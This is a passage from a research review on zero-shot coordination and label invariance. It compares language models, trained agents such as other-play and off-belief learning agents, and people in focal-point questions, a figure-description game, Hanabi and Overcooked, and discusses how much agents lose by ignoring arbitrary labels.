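where H is the score among people, M the score among the model's own answers and X the score between a person and the model. For Nottingham, H is 2.18 and the mixed score is 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. M can't be below 1, because even evenly spread answers match as often as chance. X is then at most 1.03, so the model matched people no more often than an agent choosing at random would have. If its answers agreed with each other as often as people's did, X would be only 0.44, less than half the rate expected by chance. The ceiling for Amsterdam is about 1.2.

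This result is much worse than the 30% match on open questions, where chance is close to zero. One likely reason is that a list gives models other cues to follow. Aharon and colleagues found that models often chose the first option, reasoning that another model would do the same. Choosing the first option fails if the partner sees the list in a different order, and people rarely do it. On the Nottingham questions, GPT-oss-120B also favoured options in the middle of a natural range, while people used a wider variety of cues.

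One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people chose Florida. The models tended to choose the first option until Aharon and colleagues advised them to choose one entirely different from the others. They then almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. In the version where players had to match, the models scored 2.86 and people scored 2.88, so the two groups agreed among themselves about equally often, but on different places.

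The same advice led models to choose "win nothing" from a list of prizes, while most people chose "win money". "Win nothing" is the odd one out, like the 0.9 lever, but people were drawn to the most attractive prize. With this advice, adding the model's answers to people's lowered the Nottingham score by 1.04, more than before.

More reasoning did not help either. When GPT-oss-120B reasoned for longer, its explanations often still ended with an arbitrary choice of the first option. When choosing between the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number, while people mostly chose 2000.

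A prompt about culture worked better. It told the model that it came from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a person from the same place, and that it should choose what the two of them would like to do or have. Models had split between two answers on a question about times of the week, but with this prompt nearly all chose Saturday night, as most people did. In both cities, agreement among the models rose above agreement among people.

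The prompt also reduced the damage from mixing GPT-oss-120B with people, from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam and from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham. The prompt both named a human partner and told the model what to consider, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The prompt could also misfire when the model reasoned for a long time. The model then often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year.

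The models did better with people when the label was a position on a board. In a bargaining game, two players assigned discs on a grid to one player or the other, and both lost points for each disc on which they disagreed. Each disc's distance from the players did not affect its value, so its position was a label. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss with choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. The model and a student together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two students. A program that followed a simple rule based on what people find obvious, giving every disc to the nearer player, did better still, with 66 or 76 points depending on which side it played.

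### Results on newer models

Both comparisons with people used models that are now fairly old. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, and Aharon and colleagues drew their main results from the Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss families. More recent experiments have tested newer models, but only with each other.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play simple games with copies of themselves. They told each model who its partner was and rotated the options' labels, so that a habit of choosing the first one would not count as coordination. The score is 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, and 1 for the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. The researchers chose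 payoffs that were unlikely to tie, so the models may often have coordinated on the payoffs rather than on labels.

The other 11 models were small open ones, and several scored below −0.5 in games where the two players had to choose different options. Like the older models, they did better at matching than at differing.

Hayler and colleagues found no steady improvement in newer models. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. So a newer model may follow arbitrary conventions more than its predecessor.

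### Fifty rounds with the same partner

Models that start with different labels from people might still learn to use the same ones, much as an agent in the lever game can copy its partner's last choice. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptation in a harder game. One player described one of ten abstract figures made of geometric shapes, and the other had to pick it out. After each round, the players saw whether they had succeeded and swapped roles. They played 50 rounds, and each figure came up five times.

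Jones and colleagues kept the data from 109 students. Each student played with either another student or GPT-5, and the researchers did not say which. They also had GPT-5 play with a copy of itself.

| Pair | Correct in the first 10 rounds | Correct in the last 10 rounds | Words per description, first to last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
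| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | About 30 at the end |

Two people quickly settled on short names for the figures. Two copies of GPT-5 also learned to understand each other, although their descriptions stayed long. Mixed pairs improved too, but they started 27 percentage points behind pairs of people and ended 23 points behind.

People mostly described what a figure resembled, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 listed its shapes. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse the pair's earlier wording if that wording had worked than if it had failed. In every other combination of speaker and listener, success made players stick more closely to the earlier description.

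In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short, picture-like descriptions and to shorten them as the game went on. Its messages were then about as short as people's, and 59% of its partners took it for a person, compared with 12% under the original instructions. Its accuracy with people improved slightly but stayed well below that of two people playing together. But copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions reached very high accuracy with each other. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to start with similar ways of interpreting the figures, and that imitating a partner's style is not a substitute for that similarity.

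Models can imitate their partners' wording. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that in ordinary chats, models adapted their use of various types of word to match their users' about twice as strongly as users adapted to match theirs. But shared wording is weak evidence of a shared convention. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) notes that two speakers describing the same things will use some of the same words even if neither is adapting to the other. Jones and colleagues partly answer this objection for copies of GPT-5. The copies often misunderstood each other at first, so they had more to learn than if they had only been producing the same descriptions independently.

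In the lever game, an agent that sees its partner pull lever 4 can pull it next time without knowing why the partner chose it. The figure game requires more of an agent, because one that hears "the ice skater" has to work out which figure looks like one. Designers can therefore rely on copying when partners' choices are visible and repeat exactly. When the players have to interpret each other's labels, 50 rounds may not be enough to make up for a poor start.

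### The price of invariance with language models

If a designer's machine partners are language models, the designer can use values measured on the open questions instead of invented ones. In the next table, a match is worth 1, and the last column assumes that half the partners are people and half are models like the 16 in the experiment. An agent that ignores labels has to give a random valid answer, which earns at most about 0.02 if every question except those about months and letters has at least 100 valid answers.

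| Answer the agent gives | With a person | With a model | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's most common answer | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Models' most common answer | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Most common answer in the even mix | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Random valid answer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The loss from ignoring labels rises as models replace people, from about 0.47 when every partner is a person to 0.50 with an even mix and 0.62 when every partner is a model. In the lever game with machines that ignore labels, the loss instead fell to zero as machines replaced people.

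Knowing whether a partner is a person or a model also helps less here. An agent that could always tell would earn 0.56 with an even mix of the two, only 0.05 more than an agent that gives everyone the same compromise answer. The groups' answers overlap enough for a well-chosen label to work fairly well with both.

This is not true of every question. When asked for a car manufacturer, 98% of models but only 23% of people said Toyota, while 47% of people and 2% of models said Ford. With an even mix of partners, an agent that answers Toyota earns 0.60, and one that follows people's label and answers Ford earns 0.25, less than half as much. Ford is the better answer only if people make up more than about 80% of the partners. When the question asks for a letter, "A" is nearly as common as "e" among models and far more common among people, so it is the best answer once people make up more than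 about 5% of the partners.

None of these questions has an option like the 0.9 lever that two agents could find without labels. When there is such an option, how much an agent loses by ignoring labels depends on how many models choose it. Suppose half the partners are people, of whom 72% pull the red lever and 26% pull the 0.9 lever, as estimated from the pie experiment. If the other half are invariant machines, an agent loses nothing by ignoring labels. If they are language models that split evenly between the two levers, the red lever earns 0.61 and the 0.9 lever 0.34, so an invariant agent loses 0.27. The loss would return to zero if shared written principles like those of Hayler and colleagues led all the models to pull the 0.9 lever.

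## Simulations of agents trained to ignore labels

Written principles may lead a language model to ignore labels, but the model can still use its own convention. Designers have more control over agents that learn a game from scratch, because they can make the labels useless during training. Simulations of such agents show how much two machines lose when both ignore labels, and how well agents from separate training runs then play together.

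### How other-play changes training

In Hu and colleagues' other-play program, each agent gets its own random relabelling in every episode (one complete game). The program translates everything the agent sees into that agent's private labels, and translates the agent's actions back before carrying them out.

Suppose one agent tells its partner which of the partner's cards are blue. What the first agent sees as blue may really be green, and the partner may see green as white. The partner then correctly learns which of its cards it sees as white, so the message still conveys accurate information. But a private code in which "blue" means "discard your first card" does not work, because over many episodes the partner sees each colour equally often in place of blue.

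Hu and colleagues ran each method 30 times on the lever game. As the theory predicted, other-play agents earned 0.9 with partners from any run, while self-play agents earned 1, but only with their training partners. Two machines that could have agreed on a convention in advance therefore lose 0.1, or 10% of their score, if both ignore labels. A single agent, by contrast, loses nothing by ignoring labels when its partners always pull the 0.9 lever.

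### Hanabi and the cost of ignoring colours

Hanabi is a much harder test. The players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum score is 25. Players can't see their own cards, but a partner can give a hint that points out all of a player's cards of one colour or one number. The players lose a life whenever one of them plays a card out of order, and the game ends when they have lost three. Because the supply of hints is limited, players do better if each hint means more than it literally says, and different pairs can settle on different extra meanings.

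Hu and colleagues relabelled only the five colours, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries. They added other-play to an existing self-play algorithm and trained 12 agents with each version, three on each of four network designs. In some versions the agents also had to predict whether each card was playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Base algorithm | 23.97 | 2.52 |
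| Base algorithm with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base algorithm with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base algorithm with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Ignoring colours lowered the base algorithm's self-play score by 0.04 points, or about 0.2%, which is within the margin of error and far below the 10% loss in the lever game. The loss was probably small because Hanabi agents can still give extra meanings to numbers and to the positions of cards in a hand, which this version of other-play left unchanged. In the lever game, only labels could distinguish the nine highest-reward levers from one another.

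The codes that remained after other-play also kept cross-play scores below self-play scores. One agent trained without other-play hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took that hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play removed codes of this kind, but one of the other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule is invariant because it treats all colours alike, but a stranger could not guess it. Hu and colleagues found that agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly, while more complicated networks developed more varied strategies. The prediction task also raised the cross-play score by more than other-play did, although it has nothing to do with symmetry.

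### Randomness in place of relabelling

Other-play requires a list of the game's symmetries, which designers may not have. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a standard training algorithm can often do without one. To keep agents trying alternatives, such algorithms usually give them a small bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Forkel and colleagues made this bonus much larger.

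A game with three options illustrates the effect. Two agents earn 2 if both choose the first option or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. They earn 1 if either chooses the third. With a small bonus, a slight lean towards the first option grows, because each agent's lean makes that option more attractive to the other. A large bonus pulls the agents back towards even play faster than the lean can grow. In this game, the lean stops growing once α, the weight on the bonus, passes a value between 1.0 and 1.2.

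Above that threshold, the probability of each option is proportional to

exp(Q/α)

where Q is the option's expected payoff with the current partner. For α = 1.2, this gives 28% for each of the first two options and 44% for the third. Two such players average only 0.69, because they still choose conflicting options some of the time. After training, Forkel and colleagues therefore make the policy greedy, so that it always takes its most likely action. Both players then choose the third option and earn 1, the most that two invariant players can earn here. A pair with a convention would earn 2, so ignoring labels halves the score even after this correction.

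Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of the kind they study has such a threshold. Training above it reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that policy is invariant to all the game's symmetries. The proof assumes an agent that stores separate numbers for every possible history and follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered noisy steps of ordinary size, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now state it only as a conjecture. The theorem therefore does not cover the neural networks in their experiments.

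Those networks still did very well in Hanabi. The table gives the scores of greedy policies, so any loss it shows in self-play remains after the correction. The weight on the bonus was 0.01 in the low-entropy runs and 0.05 in the high-entropy runs (0.08 with five players).

| Players | Low entropy: self-play | Low entropy: cross-play | High entropy: self-play | High entropy: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
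| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30, and the higher bonus lowered the self-play score by only 0.03 points. With five players, it lowered the self-play score by 0.77 points, or about 3%. A network that processed public and private information separately did better with five players, scoring 23.73 in self-play and 23.59 in cross-play.

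Besides the entropy bonus, cross-play scores depended on how far the algorithm relied on a learned estimate of future points instead of the points the agents went on to score. When the researchers relied more on the estimate in two-player Hanabi, the cross-play score fell from 24.48 to 7.94. The self-play score stayed at about 24.4, so testing only self-play would have missed the problem. The researchers suggest that errors in the estimate can favour one of several equivalent conventions.

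High entropy can also lead agents to an invariant policy that is far from the best one. In another example by Forkel and colleagues, matching on either of two options pays 3, and matching on a third pays 2. With a partner who chooses almost at random, the options that pay 3 have a higher expected payoff, so the greedy policy picks one of them at random. Two players who follow this policy average 1.5, whereas they would earn 2 if both chose the third option.

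The lever game has the same structure. High-entropy agents would miss the 0.9 lever because, like level-k players, they respond to a partner choosing at random. They would choose among the nine equal levers and earn 0.11 on average instead of 0.9. Forkel and colleagues found a similar problem in Yokai, another cooperative card game, where training with enough entropy to make all runs agree produced a very poor policy.

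### Treating different strategies as interchangeable

Agents can also fail to coordinate when their strategies differ by more than a relabelling. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making agents compatible with a wider range of partners. Whereas an ordinary symmetry must leave all the rules and payoffs unchanged, an expected return symmetry only has to turn the best policies, among those that still explore a little, into other policies that score equally well.

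Suppose two players score a point by choosing the same action, immediately for one action and a step later for the other. Swapping the actions is an expected return symmetry because both conventions give the same total score, but it is not an ordinary symmetry because it changes the rules. An agent trained with this symmetry has to treat the two actions alike. This protects it from a partner who might have settled on either, but it also stops two such agents from coordinating on "the action that scores first".

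Designers do not need to know these symmetries in advance. In the Hanabi experiment, each simulated designer trained six self-play agents and tried 64 random swaps of two actions. For each swap, a neural network learned to relabel the agents' observations so that the agents still scored well. The designer kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score and used them for other-play.

Agents trained by self-play alone scored 24.04 with their training partners and 4.02 in cross-play. Agents trained by other-play scored 23.81 with training partners and 8.61 in cross-play when they used all 120 colour symmetries, and 23.74 and 21.64 when they used the 11 learned symmetries. Using the learned symmetries instead of the colour symmetries lowered the score with training partners by 0.07 points and raised the cross-play score by 13. Colour symmetries helped less here than in the experiments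 by Hu and colleagues, who started from a different algorithm.

The drop in self-play score was much larger in OvercookedV2, a version of the cooking game in which the players see different information. The learned symmetries raised the average cross-play score from 6.7 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores nearly closed mainly because the agents had become much worse with their own training partners. Invariance may not explain the entire 83% loss, since the learned symmetries may have been inaccurate or the agents may have failed to find the best policy compatible with them.

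Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that their method still fails in the two-round game with two levers. No one-to-one relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat after a match" into "switch after a match", so an agent that follows one rule remains incompatible with an agent that follows the other.

### When no unique option is left

In the lever game and Hanabi, agents that ignore labels can still coordinate using cues such as an unusual payoff or the facts in a hint. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a game without such cues. Two agents have to choose the same card from five that differ only in colour and position. Each can point at cards for seven steps and then chooses one privately. A match earns a reward of 1.

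Agents trained by self-play matched their training partners every time, but matched agents from other runs only about one time in five, which is chance. Other-play agents matched at the chance rate even with their training partners. Two machines trained together therefore lose 0.8 by ignoring colours and positions in this game, compared with 0.1 in the lever game. An entropy bonus did not help either, even when the researchers raised its weight to 100,000.

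In the final tests, both agents saw the cards in the same colours and order. A shared rule such as "take the leftmost card" would have earned a full point, but other-play had trained the agents not to use one.

The researchers solved this by letting each agent see where the other was directing its attention. Their networks assign weights to parts of an image, and each agent receives a map of its partner's weights from the previous step. The map is relabelled in the same way as the rest of the image, so it still points to the right card. During training, an additional objective rewards an agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next. The two agents' attention gradually converges on one card, and both choose it.

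With this method, the agents matched 87% of the time in self-play and 82% in cross-play. They can remain invariant because they respond to what has happened in the current game, much as players in Crawford and Haller's repeated games use an accidental match as a precedent. Every part of the method was necessary. Without other-play, the agents went back to arbitrary conventions, and after removing either the partner's map or the additional objective, they matched only by chance.

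The researchers also tested it in two larger games. In the foraging game, two agents have 50 steps to collect eight apples from a grid, and both must be at an apple to pick it up. In the cooking game, a layout of OvercookedV2, only one agent can see the recipe, and the other has to infer it.

| Game | Self-play training: self-play score | Self-play training: cross-play score | Shared attention: self-play score | Shared attention: cross-play score |
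|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cards | About 1 | About 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Foraging | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 168 | 104 | 143 | 132 |

In the foraging game, shared attention raised scores in both self-play and cross-play, so the agents didn't have to give up performance with familiar partners to play better with strangers. In the cooking game, agents with shared attention lost 24 points in self-play and gained 28 in cross-play. The evidence that shared attention is better than other methods is weaker there. Other-play alone scored 117 in cross-play and high-entropy training scored 125, with standard errors of 11 and 14 points. The agents could see only part of each other's surroundings, and their views did not overlap about a third of the time.

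Agents trained with other-play can still use a feature as a label if the designer forgets to relabel it. In the cooking game, an earlier study had reported an other-play score of 47 for a similar set-up that relabelled the recipe's ingredients. The newer study relabelled the same ingredients but centred each agent's view on the agent. With a fixed view of the kitchen, agents had developed conventions tied to particular locations.

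### What scores between similar machines leave out

Most of these experiments measure cross-play between runs of the same code that start from different random numbers. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this overstates how well agents from independent programmers would coordinate. They wrote 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network design and learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 that learned Yokai well enough. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This should reassure designers who have all agreed to use other-play, but the result covers only one game and one underlying algorithm.

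Agents that all ignore labels may still fail to coordinate if their designers chose different training methods. In the lever game, an other-play agent pulls the 0.9 lever and a greedy high-entropy agent pulls one of the other nine, so they never match. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) reports that in Hanabi, agents trained with the leading zero-shot methods of the time did poorly with agents trained in other ways and needed millions of further interactions to adapt to them. In most cases, agents trained with a basic learning algorithm adapted just as quickly.

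Agents can also achieve good cross-play without being trained to ignore labels. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) presents R3D2, an agent trained only by self-play. Agents from separate training runs played about as well together as each did with itself. When paired with agents trained by other methods, R3D2 was also more robust than agents trained by methods designed for zero-shot coordination.

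None of these scores include human partners. Cross-play estimates how well a policy does with one kind of machine, when q is zero. It doesn't estimate s, r or anything else that people do. If every training run happened to produce agents that use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", their cross-play score would be excellent, but a person playing with one of them would still misread its hints.

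Hu and colleagues call cross-play a cheap proxy for coordination with people, arguing that agents that fail with other runs of their own method are unlikely to succeed with anyone else. That is plausible in Hanabi but does not hold in every game. Suppose two players must choose different doors, and nearly all people choose the left one. The best agent for human partners would always choose the right door. Two such agents would fail every time, so their cross-play score would be zero, even though each would almost never fail with a person. Hu and colleagues had to recruit human players to find out how their agents did with people.

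## Games between people and trained agents

Hu and colleagues invited 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two agents, one trained by other-play and one that was the best self-play agent published at the time. The players knew the game but were not experts, and the researchers told them nothing about either agent. Each person played one game with each agent, in random order. Some decks are much harder than others, so the researchers used every deck twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time.

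People averaged 15.75 points out of 25 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. On the same deck, people scored higher with the other-play agent 15 times out of 20 and lower three times.

These averages include the points a pair had scored before it lost its last life. Many other studies score such a game as zero. Under that rule, the two averages would be at most 13.75 and 3.75, even if every other game had been perfect.

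The self-play agent's conventions were not unusual among agents trained the same way. It averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, more than twice its score with people.

The self-play agent followed an arbitrary convention that no person shared, so the 6.6-point gap between the two averages does not measure what an agent loses by ignoring labels. In the lever game, the equivalent would be comparing an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever with one that always pulls lever 7, when people pull either the red lever or the 0.9 lever. The result shows that ignoring colours does better than following the wrong convention. To measure the loss, Hu and colleagues would also have needed an agent that follows people's own conventions.

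A hand-coded program that Eger and colleagues designed to play well with people averaged about 15 points in an earlier study, slightly less than the other-play agent. This is only weak evidence that agents lose almost no points with people by ignoring labels, because the two studies used different people and different decks, and a hand-coded program may fall far short of the best possible partner.

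### Ignoring conventions and ignoring labels

Later studies often include agents trained by off-belief learning, a method introduced in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). These agents learn to interpret their partner's past moves as if a fixed policy had chosen them, while expecting future moves to follow the policy being learned. At level 1 the fixed policy is random, so a hint conveys little beyond its literal content. At each higher level, the fixed policy is the one learned at the level below.

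An agent trained with other-play ignores labels but can still follow conventions, such as using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". A level-1 off-belief agent ignores conventions whether or not they depend on labels.

Suppose a person points to a single card to say that it is playable. This convention doesn't depend on what the colours are called, so an invariant agent could follow it. A level-1 agent would learn only that the card is, say, blue. A level-2 agent can infer some of the unstated meaning, because a level-1 partner is more likely to give certain hints when the card is playable.

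An agent that ignores human conventions can lose points that an agent that ignores only labels would keep. Estimates of how much invariance lowers scores should count only the loss from ignoring labels, but most experiments with people measure that loss together with the loss from ignoring conventions.

### Agents that learned from people

In 2021 the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held a contest in which 21 people each played two games of Hanabi with each of seven agents. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winner, Cyclone, which rates each possible move on 12 factors, such as the chance that a card is playable and whether a hint singles out one card. Kantack first made a clone of a human player by adjusting the weights of these factors until the agent agreed with 64% of 376 decisions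 from Kantack's own games. Kantack then looked for weights that helped the agent score well when it played with the clone.

Cyclone averaged 16.5 points with people, about 4 more than an off-belief agent in the same contest. This is close to the missing comparison, since only Cyclone had learned from a person. But the agents also differed in basic design, so human data may not explain the whole difference in score.

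Ignoring colours cannot explain the 4 points either. None of Cyclone's 12 factors refers to a particular colour, so its basic strategy also treats colours alike. Cyclone does use the human custom of singling out playable cards, which raised scores significantly in Kantack's experiments during development. An invariant agent could have used this custom too.

Two larger studies with people each leave out one side of the comparison. In one of them, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 241 people play Hanabi with other-play agents, off-belief agents and hand-coded programs. Siu and colleagues excluded agents that imitate people because the developers had not released those models. They also found that a team's score only weakly predicted how much people liked their partner, so the points an agent loses may not be what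 matters most to the people who play with it.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports games between people and two agents trained on human play, but none with an invariant agent. The agents tended to do better with non-experts. Experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, did clearly better with other experts. The training data came from a single website that few experts use. An agent that has learned one group's conventions may therefore lose some of its advantage with another group.

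Research on the cooking game Overcooked doesn't settle the question either. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent without human data. A neural network generated its training partners, and a second learner searched for those whose scores with the agent fell furthest below their scores with copies of themselves. When playing with real people, the agent outperformed agents trained by five earlier methods. Since these methods also differ in how they create and select partners, the result can't show what human data would have added.

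### Simulated people

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built agents to stand in for human Hanabi players, because games with people are expensive and hard to repeat. They started with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. The players in these games used a published collection of strategies called the H-group conventions. The researchers trained neural networks to predict a human player's next move from everything that player had seen so far.

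The resulting clones played like people in familiar situations but often failed in unfamiliar ones. When a two-player clone played with a copy of itself, the pair lost all its lives in 11% to 18% of games. With three players, the figure was 66% to 76%. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore let the clones improve through self-play, but penalised them for departing from human habits. Training minimised

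(1 − λ)·L + λ·D(clone, player)

where L is the usual self-play loss, which falls as the agent scores better, and D measures how far the improved player's move probabilities are from the original clone's. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the penalty counts. The two simulated players for two-player games then averaged 22.6 and 23.0 with copies of themselves and almost never lost all their lives.

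The simulated players became slightly less like people in the process. Their most likely move matched the human move 63% of the time in games they had not seen, down from 66% and 71% for the clones. A person could often reasonably make any of several moves, and the human move was among the simulated players' four most likely choices 95% of the time. They also gave hints about as often as people do. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested them in games with real people.

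The table shows how several agents scored in two-player games with these simulated people. A game counts as zero if the pair loses all its lives. A "best response to a clone" is an agent trained with a fixed clone of human play as its partner.

| Agent | Human games used | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone, full data | 101,096 | 22.59 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
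| Best response to a clone, small sample | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |

Other-play's median score is much higher than its average because it usually did well but sometimes scored zero. If the pair averaged about 20 points in games where they kept at least one life, they must have scored zero in roughly 30% of games.

The agent with the full human data scored 8.7 points more than other-play. Ignoring colours cannot explain a difference that large, because the off-belief agent also had no human data and still scored 7.1 points more than other-play, only 1.6 points less than the agent with the full data. With the small sample, the agent trained on human play scored 1.6 points less than the off-belief agent, so human data helped only in large amounts.

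No policy can average more than 25, so a designer who chose the off-belief agent would lose at most 4.0 points with these partners. Off-belief learning starts from a random policy, which gives the agent no reason to treat red differently from blue. If the finished agent does treat colours alike, then requiring colour invariance also reduces the best possible score with these partners by at most 4.0 points. The 1.6-point difference is a more realistic estimate of the loss, but part of it may come from human conventions that work the same way for every colour.

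A cleaner experiment would train two agents with the same clone of human play, but reshuffle the clone's colours in every game for one of them. Both agents could learn every human convention that treats colours alike, so any difference between them would come from colour. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Dizdarević and colleagues made this comparison.

The agents rank in the same order with other simulated people, but their scores differ. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), an other-play agent averaged only 8.55 with Clone Bot, a program trained on human games. *Off-Belief Learning* reports that in three-player games, off-belief agents of every level did better with Clone Bot than other-play did. Other-play's score with simulated people depends heavily on the particular agents, as the difference between 8.55 and 13.91 shows.

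Language models scored lower than the best of these agents in two-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the state of the game in words, without training in Hanabi, and it averaged 5.43 points with the simulated people. A written description of the H-group conventions raised its average to 9.91. Each figure comes from only 100 games, but the increase suggests that a model can use human conventions it has only read about.

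The best agent for people need not be the best one for machines. Siu and colleagues paired many published Hanabi agents with one another and found that a version of other-play averaged 16.4 points with agents of other types, while a level-4 off-belief agent averaged 13.5. With simulated people, off-belief learning had the higher score, 21.0 to 13.9. If these results all came from the same two agents, the break-even share of people would be

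q = (16.4 − 13.5) / [(16.4 − 13.5) + (21.0 − 13.9)] ≈ 0.29

Other-play would then be better only if people made up less than 29% of the partners. The 29% is only an illustration, because the two experiments used different versions of other-play, but it does show that q matters even when neither agent uses human labels.

### What people read into a hint

Scores don't reveal why an agent does badly with people. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, therefore measured how much safer people's plays were than the literal content of the hints implied. They define

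convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

The prediction uses only the cards a player can see and what the hints literally said. For example, suppose the hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue, with a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. After removing every card the player can see, eight possible cards remain:

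- one each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and red 5;
- one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5.

Three of the eight are playable, so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players played 100 cards in such situations and only 10 failed, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choice of moves conveys nothing beyond its literal content.

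They applied the measure to games between people, simulated games between rule-based agents, and games that Eger and colleagues recorded between people and three AI partners. The partner called Outer gives informative hints without considering what the person will do next. Intentional chooses hints to prompt a particular action. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard. Because the percentages in the table are rounded, the gaps may differ slightly from the differences between them.

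| Whose plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners, overall | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

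Outer's hints carried slightly more literal information than the other two partners' hints because they ruled out a larger share of the possible cards in the person's hand. Yet when people played a card immediately after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time with Outer, compared with about 8% with the other two. People seem to have read the hints as suggestions to play, and the cards Outer pointed to were less often playable.

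The contrast holds within individuals. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full. Two participants supplied 53% of all the human plays with AI partners, but when Fukushima and colleagues removed them, the difference between Full and Outer fell only from 17.9 to 17.6 points. Giving every participant equal weight lowered the overall gap with AI partners from 16.4 to 14.6 points.

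The gap between human pairs is harder to compare with the rest. Those players came from hanab.live, whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players would probably have a smaller gap. The rule-based agents had little chance to show a gap because in 82% of their plays the card was certain to be playable, which made the predicted failure rate zero.

A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean better play. Full took risks based on what it inferred from people's hints. Its own plays had a gap of 16.9 points, but 15% of them failed. Intentional and Outer played almost only safe cards, so they had gaps near zero and almost never failed. Scores have to be calculated separately. If losing all lives counts as zero, games with Outer averaged 2.9 points and games with Intentional averaged 12.1.

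The 9.2-point gap between those averages shows how much a partner can lose by ignoring what people infer from a hint. It doesn't measure the effect of ignoring labels, because Intentional's method of choosing hints doesn't depend on particular colours.

Fukushima and colleagues also found a possible reason why off-belief learning scores highly with simulated people. When copies of the same agent played together, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 19.9 at level 4 and 21.7 at level 5. Agents at the higher levels evidently infer more from hints than their literal content, even though they didn't learn from human games. Human pairs have a similar gap, but people and off-belief agents may still interpret the same hint differently.

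### Why Hanabi may understate the price

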